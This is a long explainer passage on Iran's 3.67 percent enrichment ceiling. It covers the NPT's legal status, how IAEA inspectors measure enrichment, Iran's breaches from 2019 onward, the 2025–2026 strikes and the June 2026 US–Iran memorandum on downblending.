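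Gharibabadi is right about the text, but the test is hard to apply in time. Diversion depends on what a state does with its material, and a state with a large stock of 60 percent uranium could comply until the week it decided to build a bomb. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level long before that. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran* reports that on another occasion Gharibabadi also dismissed the view of the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, that 60 percent is nearly weapons-grade, calling it legally and technically unfounded. The legal objection holds, but the technical one fails because 60 percent uranium has already had about 98 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons-grade.

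The treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the treaty's right to nuclear energy as including it, and the United States has long denied this. The 2015 deal let both keep their view by referring to Iran's "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under the relevant articles" and never to a right to enrich. It describes Iran's commitments as voluntary and adds that they set no precedent for any other state or for rights under the treaty. The ceiling was also conditional from the start, because Iran put on record that it would treat new nuclear-related sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, in whole or in part.

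Only the Security Council had imposed a binding limit on Iran's enrichment. From 2006, its resolutions demanded that Iran suspend enrichment altogether. The 2015 deal ended those resolutions but included a procedure for restoring them if a party complained of serious non-performance. Britain, France and Germany started that procedure in August 2025, and since its completion in September they have regarded the old demand as back in force. Iran, Russia and China reject that view.

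It is easy to mistake the deal's number for a rule of the treaty. On 5 December 2026, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that the treaty gives countries a right to enrich for civilian purposes up to a fixed level. Accounts differ on the figure he gave. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* gives it as 3.75 percent. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, gives it as "three point something percent". It also mentions analysts who believe he was thinking of the 3.67 percent in the 2015 deal, but neither that figure nor 3.75 percent is in the treaty.

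Guterres was trying to help by proposing that Washington accept Iranian enrichment in return for the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, at a time when the United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna still corrected him the next day. It said the treaty sets no limits on enrichment for peaceful purposes, and gave as examples "20 percent for radioisotopes or above 20 percent for naval propulsion". *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, also reports the mission's claim that no other binding international instrument sets a 3 percent ceiling.

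The mission was correct about the treaty. Its wider claim is also correct within its scope, although a government that accepts the restored Security Council resolutions would say the binding limit is even lower. Iran had a practical reason to object to a friendly mistake. If 3.67 percent became known as the treaty's limit, a temporary concession would become a permanent duty, and Iran could no longer ask for anything in exchange for it. The two uses the mission chose would also raise a ceiling based on civilian need more than any others.

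### Too high, too short or unfair?

Supporters of the 3.67 percent ceiling usually defend it together with the limits on stock and centrifuges, because only the combination kept Iran about a year from a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium. Hibbs doubted that such calculations measure the real threat. He argued that states that wanted nuclear weapons have mostly sought them through secret, dedicated programmes rather than by diverting declared material. On that view, the powers could be more flexible about declared centrifuges if Iran gave inspectors more access and answered their questions about past weapons work.

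Advocates of zero enrichment point out that producing 3.67 percent uranium takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A lawful plant also trains staff, keeps suppliers in business and makes it harder to recognise parts bought for a secret one. If Iran had no lawful plant, any working centrifuge would be a violation, whatever the enrichment level of its product. Iran also had little civilian need for enrichment, so it would lose little electricity by giving it up. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and then built four power reactors.

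Iran answers that a country dependent on foreign fuel can lose its supply, and its experience with the French plant gives this argument some force. An international fuel reserve, such as the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan that the 2015 deal mentions, weakens the argument but does not remove it, because the bank stores enriched uranium and does not make fuel assemblies.

The stronger objection to zero enrichment is that Iran has refused it for two decades. The Security Council demanded a halt in 2006, when Iran was testing a cascade of 164 centrifuges, and by late 2013 Iran was running about 10,200. In June 2025, while Washington was insisting on zero, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, called enrichment a red line, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. Iran International reported senior members of parliament as saying that enrichment was a matter of national sovereignty and that no agreement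 was possible unless Iran's right to enrich was recognised. Iran also criticised two Western compromises, a temporary freeze and a shared fuel consortium.

The bombing that began later that month changed what zero enrichment would require in practice. When the negotiators chose 3.67 percent, zero would have meant dismantling thousands of working centrifuges. With the known plants destroyed or badly damaged, it would mean not rebuilding them, which is a smaller concession for Iran and easier to observe from outside. The dispute over principle remains, and a ban on future enrichment would not affect the existing stock of 60 percent uranium.

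Another complaint concerns the ceiling's expiry. The deal's preface looks forward to the "gradual evolution" of Iran's enrichment into a commercial programme, and the annex let Iran begin producing complete advanced centrifuges after ten years, at up to 200 a year of each of two types. Greater capacity would have made the ceiling less effective even before it expired. A plant with ten times the capacity first allowed could make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium alone in about six weeks, and it would not break the 3.67 percent rule until it began. In January 2031 the ceiling, the stock limit and the ban on highly enriched uranium would all have ended. Supporters could reply that Iran would not have signed a permanent ceiling, and that fifteen years of inspections would show whether it could be trusted without one. But under the deal, the limits would have expired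 whatever the inspectors had concluded about Iran's intentions.

Iran complains that it alone had to accept a ceiling. Its envoy at the UN General Assembly accused the IAEA and the Security Council of "blatant hypocrisy" in October 2026, according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026). TRT World's *Iran accuses US of breaking nuclear treaty obligations at UN meeting* reports that at that year's conference to review the NPT, Iran's UN mission accused the United States of ignoring its own duty to disarm for 56 years. Russia supports Iran's claim to a right to nuclear energy. Its envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, dismissed the American call for Iran to abandon its programme, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026).

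The complaint is factually accurate. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and none of them is under a ceiling like Iran's. But the IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and it has never made such a finding against the other four. Secrecy alone does not explain the difference in treatment, since Brazil also developed enrichment in secret, before it joined the treaty. The deal treated the ceiling as a way to rebuild confidence and promised that, once Iran had fulfilled its terms, other states would treat its programme like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons. Iran could accept the 3.67 percent ceiling because it had an end date, which the deal's critics wanted to remove more than any other feature.

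## How do inspectors check an enrichment level?

Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a cylinder of uranium in minutes with a gamma-ray detector. A laboratory can measure a sample far more precisely, but this takes weeks. Inspectors can also wipe dust from surfaces inside a plant for analysis. From 2016 to 2021, a monitor on the pipes at Natanz gave the IAEA continuous readings. All of these methods require access to the plant, and the IAEA has had no access to any Iranian enrichment plant since June 2025.

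### Cylinders and samples

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays, most strongly at an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts. An inspector holds a detector against a steel cylinder of UF6 and counts the rays at that energy. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays, so the detector picks up only those from the outermost layer, and the count depends on the share of uranium-235 in that layer rather than on how much uranium the cylinder holds. The inspector corrects for the thickness of the steel and compares the result with a reference sample of known enrichment.

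The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the accuracy that inspectors should achieve under ordinary working conditions. The agency derives the figures from more than thirty years of paired measurements by inspectors and plant operators. For low-enriched UF6 behind 12.5 mm of steel, the standard uncertainty is between 2.7 and 6.7 percent of the reading, depending on the detector. About two-thirds of readings should fall within that margin of the true value.

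At 3.67 percent enrichment, this means an error of 0.10 to 0.25 percentage points. Even the most accurate of these detectors could not reliably distinguish a cylinder at the permitted limit from one at 3.8 percent. It would easily detect enrichment to 4.5 percent, the level Iran reached in 2019, though a reading from the least accurate detector might leave some doubt. Any of them would detect a cylinder at 20 percent.

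For a more exact measurement, inspectors send 5 to 10 grams of UF6 to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer turns the uranium into charged particles and separates the two isotopes by weight so that technicians can measure their ratio. The target uncertainty for low-enriched uranium is 0.07 to 0.14 percent of the reading. Sampling adds about 0.1 percent, because a few grams may not exactly represent the whole cylinder. At 3.67 percent enrichment, the combined error is about 0.005 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 3.67 from 3.69. The 2015 ceiling could therefore be enforced to its second decimal place, but this required laboratory analysis.

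The IAEA says sampling and analysis can take three weeks or longer, mostly because of the time needed to ship a sample from Iran to Austria. By the earlier breakout estimates, three weeks is more than half the time Iran would have needed to turn 20 percent uranium into material for one bomb.

### What dust can reveal

Small amounts of UF6 escape from every enrichment plant when operators connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles that settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe those surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for uranium particles. A typical particle is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and weighs a few trillionths of a gram.

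Laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles because an average would hide the unusual ones. If a swipe cloth held a thousand particles at 3.5 percent and one of the same size at 60 percent, the average would still be below 3.6 percent. Particles also remain in a building for years, so a swipe can reveal enrichment that ended long before the inspectors arrived.

But a particle does not show how much uranium the plant made at that level, and the particle may have come from somewhere else. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran blamed contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, and the IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this explanation.

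### The monitor at Natanz

In January 2016 the IAEA began using an online enrichment monitor, designed by American national laboratories, to check that enrichment at Natanz stayed within the 3.67 percent ceiling. The monitor also counts gamma rays, but gas in a pipe is much less dense than the uranium in a full cylinder, so most of the rays escape. As the US Department of Energy explains, the count therefore depends on both the enrichment level and the amount of gas in the pipe. A high count could mean that the gas is more enriched or that there is more of it.

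The monitor resolves this by measuring pressure and temperature, which together give the density of the gas. Density rises with pressure and falls with temperature. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, give the formula:

enrichment = K × (R − B) / ρ

R is the number of gamma rays counted per second, B is the background and ρ is the density of the gas. K is a constant that depends on the pipe and the detector, and the team found it by testing gas of known enrichment. With their simplest counting method, K was 0.467. A net count of 8.6 per second at a density of 0.87 kg per cubic metre means an enrichment level of 4.6 percent, and the same count at half the density would mean 9.2 percent.

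The background includes gamma rays from the room and from uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe. To separate the background from the signal, the monitor records counts in ten-minute blocks and compares them over a period when the pressure changes, for example when operators attach or remove cylinders. Counts from the gas rise and fall with its density, while the background stays the same. A plot of counts against density is a straight line. Its slope gives the enrichment level, and its value at zero density gives the background.

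March-Leuba and colleagues tested the monitor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with gas at five enrichment levels between 0.71 and 93.7 percent. Their values for K were uncertain by 1.3 to 2.6 percent. Their pressure readings were accurate to about 1 torr, or 1/760 of normal air pressure. That adds an error of 2.5 percent at 40 torr, roughly the pressure in the pipes where the monitor is meant to be installed, and nearly 7 percent at 15 torr. For the 93.7 percent gas, which was at 15 torr or less, the formula with K at 0.467 gives about 100 percent. An error of that size would matter in an inventory of weapon-grade uranium, but not in a test of whether gas is below 3.67 percent.

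The monitor becomes less accurate as uranium builds up inside the pipe, because the deposits emit the same gamma rays as the gas. Analysts can estimate and subtract the deposits' contribution, but this takes extra work and adds uncertainty. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a prototype that measures the gas and the deposits separately, using several detectors with two fields of view.

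An operator might also try to falsify the monitor's results. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pressure readings generally come from instruments that the plant operator controls. If an operator made the gauge show twice the true pressure, the calculated enrichment would fall by half. The IAEA says that all the monitor's components at Natanz were in boxes under the agency's seal, with special paint to reveal tampering. The system encrypted its data and could run on batteries.

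Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, explain that the monitor is designed to sit outside the centrifuge halls. This makes it easier to install and maintain, but it measures only gas that reaches its pipe. An operator could produce more highly enriched uranium in part of a plant and remove it inside the hall, so the IAEA still needed cameras, seals and inspector visits.

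| Method | What it measures | Uncertainty at 3.67 percent | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma detector | Outer layer of uranium in one cylinder | 0.10 to 0.25 points | Minutes |
| Mass spectrometry | A few grams from one cylinder | About 0.005 points | Three weeks or more |
| Swipe sample | Single particles of dust | Varies with the particle | Weeks to months |
| Online monitor | Gas passing through one pipe | About 0.1 points if the pipe is clean | Continuous |

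### One reading or a full inventory

A limit on enrichment is easier to check than a limit on quantity because one reliable reading above the ceiling proves a breach, whatever the other cylinders contain.

To check a total, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. The two figures never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and some uranium stays in the equipment, as it did when Iran converted its 20 percent gas to oxide. Inspectors have to decide whether the gap is a normal loss, a measurement error or a sign of diversion. Lebrun and colleagues note that online monitors on the incoming and outgoing pipes, combined with weight measurements, can also track uranium-235 through a plant in nearly real time.

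Any number of readings below the ceiling cannot prove that the untested cylinders comply. A continuous monitor was so useful at Natanz because it measured everything that left through the declared pipe, whereas inspectors taking samples had to choose which cylinders to test.

None of these methods can check a plant that inspectors don't know about. If Iran had enriched uranium to 90 percent at a secret plant, the readings at Natanz could still have been below 3.67 percent. To find such a plant, inspectors rely on other evidence, such as satellite images, records of how many centrifuges a country has built, and visits to places it has not declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary inspection agreement, gives the IAEA broader rights to information and access for this purpose.

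### The particles at Fordow

Swipe samples from Fordow have twice contained uranium enriched above the level Iran had declared. Inspectors took the first in February 2012, when Iran was enriching to 20 percent there, and laboratories found particles enriched to as much as 27 percent. The IAEA reported this to its member states in May, about fourteen weeks after taking the samples. Iran replied that such particles could form for technical reasons beyond the operator's control. That August the IAEA said its assessment did not contradict this explanation.

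The second case was more alarming because swipes taken at Fordow in January 2023, when Iran was enriching to 60 percent there, contained particles of up to 83.7 percent, close to weapon-grade. The IAEA reported this at the end of February. Iran said the enrichment level might have fluctuated unintentionally when it began 60 percent production in November 2022, or when operators replaced a feed cylinder. By May the IAEA had concluded that its information was consistent with this account, and it had no further questions at that stage.

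Brief overshoots are physically plausible. Operators tune a cascade for a steady flow of gas, and if they draw off less product than usual, for example during start-up, the centrifuges separate the gas further before it leaves. But the second overshoot was much larger. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the 27 percent particles was about 1.5 times that of 20 percent uranium, while the ratio in the 83.7 percent particles was 3.4 times that of 60 percent uranium.

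Inspectors could not tell from the particles alone whether the second overshoot was an accident or a short deliberate test. A cylinder of gas above 60 percent would have been much stronger evidence of deliberate production, but the IAEA's later inventories list no such material. The agency accepted Iran's explanation as possible but did not confirm it.

During an unannounced visit to Fordow on 21 January 2023, inspectors also found, without measuring any uranium, that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, a more powerful model than the IR-1. The new setup differed substantially from the one Iran had declared, and Iran had not notified the IAEA in advance, although its inspection agreement required it to. Iran said an inspector had made a mistake, but the IAEA maintained that the undeclared change was inconsistent with the agreement.

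If inspectors can arrive at short notice, a visit can give an earlier warning than a sample, because new connections appear before any richer uranium does.

### How the IAEA lost access

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the 2015 deal's extra monitoring measures, the Additional Protocol, and a rule that required it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran made and tested centrifuges, so it could no longer track how many machines Iran had. At first the cameras installed under the deal continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings.

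In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not cooperating over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran had 27 cameras and the online monitor at Natanz removed. Other cameras remained, and inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's 1974 agreement and check the enrichment level there. Those visits made the 2023 discoveries at Fordow possible. But the IAEA could no longer say much about what Iran might be building elsewhere.

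The visits to the enrichment plants stopped on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and the IAEA carried out ten at undamaged sites in October and November. Its board then passed a resolution on 20 November calling for full cooperation and information about the uranium stock. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement.

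Some inspections continued after that. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again.

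Inspectors went back to the Bushehr power plant on 1 June. During the IAEA's next reporting period Iran gave them no access to any nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September. The plant's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so checking that fuel does not show what Iran has done with its own uranium.

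### What the IAEA knows now

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It put the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kg was in the form of UF6:

| Enrichment level | Uranium in UF6 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg |

This estimate was well founded because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent uranium, and the agency had to estimate only the remaining 8 kg from other information, such as the plants' operating records. But it describes the stock before the attacks. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

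The bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved, diluted or enriched some of it since. The IAEA cannot confirm whether Iran has stopped enriching or how many centrifuges Iran has. When journalists write that Iran "has" 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium, they are presenting an estimate from June 2025 as a current measurement.

The IAEA has some evidence about where the uranium is. Before the war, Iran stored UF6 enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying, and the agency has not been able to go inside.

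The IAEA knows even less about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network, although a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. The IAEA does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran says the site was attacked but has not said whether it held uranium. If Iran had still been following the early-notice rule, the agency would have learned about the plant when Iran decided to build it.

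The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not done so for nearly eighteen months. Inspectors normally use seals and cameras to keep a record that material they have already measured stays in place. They have lost that record at the bombed sites, so they would have to locate and measure the material again. They could quickly check a single cylinder with a gamma detector, but accounting for the whole stock could mean searching damaged buildings and tunnels.

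Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow. This November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its findings confidential. Iran has a practical reason for concern, since an attacker could use a list of where its remaining uranium is to choose targets.

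In February 2026, the IAEA responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that Iran could not make its legal obligations conditional on the removal of threats. The agency has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and proposed a gradual return. The United States, Britain, France and Germany are less patient. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

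## What happened when Iran went above the ceiling?

Iran kept to the 3.67 percent ceiling for three and a half years, including fourteen months after the United States left the 2015 deal. It then enriched to about 4.5 percent in July 2019, 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent in April 2021, each time with machines it already had. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium. The main nuclear clause of a June 2026 memorandum between Washington and Tehran called for diluting that stock, but the agreement collapsed in July before any dilution began.

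### The first breach

In its quarterly reports from January 2016, the IAEA found no enrichment above 3.67 percent and no stock above 300 kg of UF6. Iran exceeded only one limit in those years, the one on heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water. It did so twice in 2016, by less than 1 percent, and sent the surplus abroad.

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that it had expiry dates and did not cover Iran's missiles or armed allies, but he did not accuse Iran of breaking the ceiling. By November the United States had restored sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while Britain, France and Germany tried, mostly without success, to keep some trade going.

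In early May 2019 the United States ended the exemptions that had let a few countries keep buying Iranian oil. It also threatened sanctions against anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, which was how Iran had been expected to stay under the limit on its enriched uranium stock. On 8 May Iran announced that it would stop observing that limit, and gave the remaining parties sixty days to restore its oil and banking income. On 1 July the IAEA measured the stock at 205 kg of uranium, about 2 kg over the limit.

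When the sixty days ran out, Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, announced that Iran would exceed 3.67 percent. Inspectors confirmed a day later, on 8 July, that it had done so, and the level settled at about 4.5 percent. Some officials said Iran needed fuel for the Bushehr power reactor, although Russia was already supplying that fuel. Officials mostly presented the step as a response to sanctions and said Iran would reverse it if it received sanctions relief. The operators reached the higher level by reducing the flow of gas through the cascades, which required no new equipment.

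Making one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium takes 1,457 SWU from 3.67 percent material and 1,281 from 4.5 percent, by the method used earlier. The difference is two weeks' work for the plant the deal allowed. Breaking the stock limit had a much larger effect. Iran needed nearly a year to make that material when it had at most 300 kg of UF6 to start from, but about three and a half months with as much 4.5 percent uranium as it wanted. So Iran had eliminated most of the time it needed before it enriched anything above 5 percent, and nearly all of that reduction came from the larger stock.

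In January 2020, days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran declared that it no longer accepted any limit on its centrifuges, uranium stockpile or enrichment level. But it kept enriching to about 4.5 percent for another year.

### 20 and then 60 percent

On 27 November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Within a week, parliament passed a law over the objections of President Hassan Rouhani's government. The law ordered the atomic energy organisation to make at least 120 kg of 20 percent uranium a year, a minimum slightly below the 129 kg needed for one bomb.

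Iran told the IAEA on 31 December 2020 that it planned to enrich uranium to 20 percent, and began on 4 January 2021 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It used six cascades totaling 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, which the 2015 deal had let it keep there on condition that no uranium was fed into them. Operators connected the cascades in pairs, as they had before the interim deal required them to disconnect the pipes between them.

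Iran moved to 60 percent even faster. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges, and Iran again blamed Israel. It notified the IAEA of the move on 13 April, and by 17 April inspectors had confirmed that the pilot plant at Natanz was enriching uranium to as much as 60 percent. Rouhani called the enrichment a response to the sabotage. Iran's official purpose was to make medical isotopes, the justification Fitzpatrick had worried about ten years earlier. By early 2022 Iran had turned only about 2 kg of the uranium into targets for producing isotopes.

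The table gives the stocks in the IAEA's reports, by weight of uranium. The last column uses the earlier method and keeps the plant's capacity fixed at 4,500 SWU a year, so it shows only the effect of larger and more highly enriched stocks.

| IAEA report | All enriched uranium | Up to 20 percent | Up to 60 percent | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 174 kg | none | none | 12 months |
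| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | none | none | 3.4 months |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | 17.6 kg | none | 3.1 months |
| November 2021 | 2,490 kg | 113.8 kg | 17.7 kg | 3.5 weeks |
| May 2022 | 3,809 kg | 238.4 kg | 43.1 kg | 9 days |
| November 2024 | 6,604 kg | 839.2 kg | 182.3 kg | 9 days |
| May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 274.5 kg | 408.6 kg | 9 days |

American officials' estimates fell in much the same way. In January 2021 Antony Blinken, about to become secretary of state, gave an estimate of three or four months. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that it would take about twelve days. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it would probably take less than a week. By then Iran had installed thousands of more powerful centrifuges, so the true time was shorter than the table's nine days.

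After May 2022, more 60 percent uranium did not shorten the time Iran needed to make its first bomb, but each additional 42 kg or so was enough for another one. The stock grew fastest at the end. In November 2024, Iran offered to cap its 60 percent stock at around 185 kg. Western governments thought this was too little and had the IAEA's board censure Iran anyway. Iran responded by feeding its Fordow centrifuges 20 percent uranium instead of 5 percent. More than two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium from 5 to 60 percent is done by the time it reaches 20 percent, so the same centrifuges could make more than three times as much 60 percent uranium. Over the next six months, the 60 percent stock more than doubled while the 20 percent stock shrank by two-thirds.

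### Fast to raise, impossible to unlearn

In 2019, Iran went above the ceiling a day after announcing that it would. On each of the two later occasions, it took four days. The 2015 deal had limited how Iran could use its centrifuges but left thousands of them connected and working. It also let Iran test small numbers of advanced centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, and Iran used two cascades of those models, the IR-4 and the IR-6, to reach 60 percent. Any ceiling would have been almost as easy to cross unless the deal had also removed the centrifuges.

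Iran could use the ceiling to send signals because it was easy to cross. Going from 3.67 to 4.5 percent did little for a weapons programme, but inspectors could measure the change within a day and every foreign ministry understood it. Iran could also reverse it just as quickly. In 2023 Iran used the same method in the other direction. During quiet talks with Washington, it cut production of 60 percent uranium to about a third of the earlier rate, and it later diluted some of the stock. By the end of that year, production had returned to the earlier rate.

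Iran could raise enrichment as a signal only so many times, however. The small step in 2019 brought it almost no relief, so the next steps were larger. After 60 percent, the only step left was weapon grade, which would probably have brought an attack. Iran instead let its stockpile of enriched uranium grow, and stopping enrichment would not shrink it again.

Iran also kept the experience it had gained. In four years its engineers learned how to run full cascades of advanced centrifuges, how to enrich uranium from under 5 percent to 60 percent with little equipment, and how such cascades behave when something goes wrong. During the 2021 and 2022 talks on restoring the deal, Iran could have shipped out or diluted its uranium and put the new centrifuges into storage. American officials still concluded that a restored deal would leave Iran well under a year from a bomb's worth of material, because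 Iran could bring better machines back into use faster than before. The talks failed over Iran's demand for guarantees against another American withdrawal and over the IAEA's questions about old, undeclared uranium.

### Did the ceiling fail, or the bargain around it?

Critics of the 2015 deal can point out that the limit was supposed to last until 2031 but lasted only until 2019, and that six years later Iran had a stock of enriched uranium that no civilian programme would need. The deal's defenders reply that Iran complied while it was receiving sanctions relief in return.

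The evidence suggests that the bargain failed before the ceiling did. If the ceiling had been unworkable in itself, we would expect Iran to have broken it while the bargain held, broken it secretly at a declared plant, or exploited ambiguity about what 3.67 percent meant. The IAEA found none of these before July 2019. Iran breached the ceiling after the sanctions returned. It announced each breach, and inspectors confirmed them within days.

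That does not account for everything Iran did. Iran began enriching to 20 percent two months after Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin the deal, won the presidency. It began enriching to 60 percent in the second week of talks about how to restore the deal. If Iran only wanted the old terms back, it had less reason to escalate then, although the two acts of sabotage gave Iranian hardliners an argument for doing so. By 2025 Iran was making far more highly enriched uranium than it needed for bargaining.

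If, as its defenders concede, the ceiling holds only while both sides keep their commitments, and a party can cross it in four days, then its value is the warning it gives and the time left to act. The warning came each time. But the United States had already reimposed most of the sanctions it could have threatened, and the Europeans did not use their power to restore the UN sanctions until 2025. So for six years nobody had a response to the breaches between a protest and an air strike.

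### Two wars and a missing stock

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), a Reuters account.

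By the IAEA's measure, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, which agrees with the 42 kg per bomb used here. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* gives a range of 10 to 15 weapons. The upper figure is reasonable if a designer could build a bomb with about 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium instead of 28.

After the bombing in June 2025, Iran no longer had any enrichment plant known to be working, and outsiders could no longer check its uranium stock. The bombing greatly lengthened the time Iran would need to make weapons-grade uranium using only known plants. It did little to reduce the risk that Iran would use a small secret plant, for which its 60 percent uranium would be the ideal feed.

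At the end of September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions and, in their view, the old demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Their power to do so would have expired three weeks later.

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the head of the IAEA attended both rounds to advise on verification. On 27 February the mediator, Oman's foreign minister Badr al-Busaidi, told American television that the two sides now agreed that Iran's stock would be "downblended to the lowest level possible" and made into fuel. DeCamp (2026), in *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended Inside Iran*, quotes the interview to support the view that the offer was available before the war. This is one mediator's account, which he qualified with "in my view". He also said that turning the stock into fuel would be irreversible,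 but a state can dissolve fresh fuel and recover the uranium.

The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The fighting lasted forty days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to its enemies' shipping and the United States blockaded Iran's ports, so enrichment was now one of several issues in dispute.

### "Minimum methodology"

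The United States had wanted the uranium out of Iran. In early June the Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya reported that Iran had agreed to send part of it to a third country. Xinhua's *Iran dismisses uranium transfer claim* (2026) reports that the Iranian agency Fars denied this the same week, citing a source close to the negotiators. A week later the news site Axios, citing a single unnamed official, reported that Trump accepted dilution inside Iran as one possible solution. Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran's Enriched Uranium* (2026) relayed the Axios report, which proved correct.

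The United States released the text on 17 June. In paragraph 8, as published in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agree to settle what happens to the "stockpiled enriched material" through a mechanism still to be negotiated, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision. PBS published the same wording, which an official had read to reporters. The parties also agree to discuss enrichment and Iran's "nuclear needs", a phrase close to the "practical needs" of the 2013 deal.

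So the only firm commitment was to a method and a place, with no enrichment level to dilute to, no deadline and no future ceiling. The word "minimum" allowed American officials to say that something more, such as export, was still possible, and Iran to say that it had agreed to nothing beyond dilution. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who was helping to mediate, described the clause as a compromise. He said in an interview on 21 June that the Americans had asked for export and the talks had arrived at dilution, according to Илюхин's *Иран и США договорились снизить обогащение урана, заявил МИД Пакистана*.

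Even this depended on a further agreement. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the memorandum waived sanctions without permanently ending them. According to Iran Watch, the parties set an extendable sixty-day deadline to negotiate the rest.

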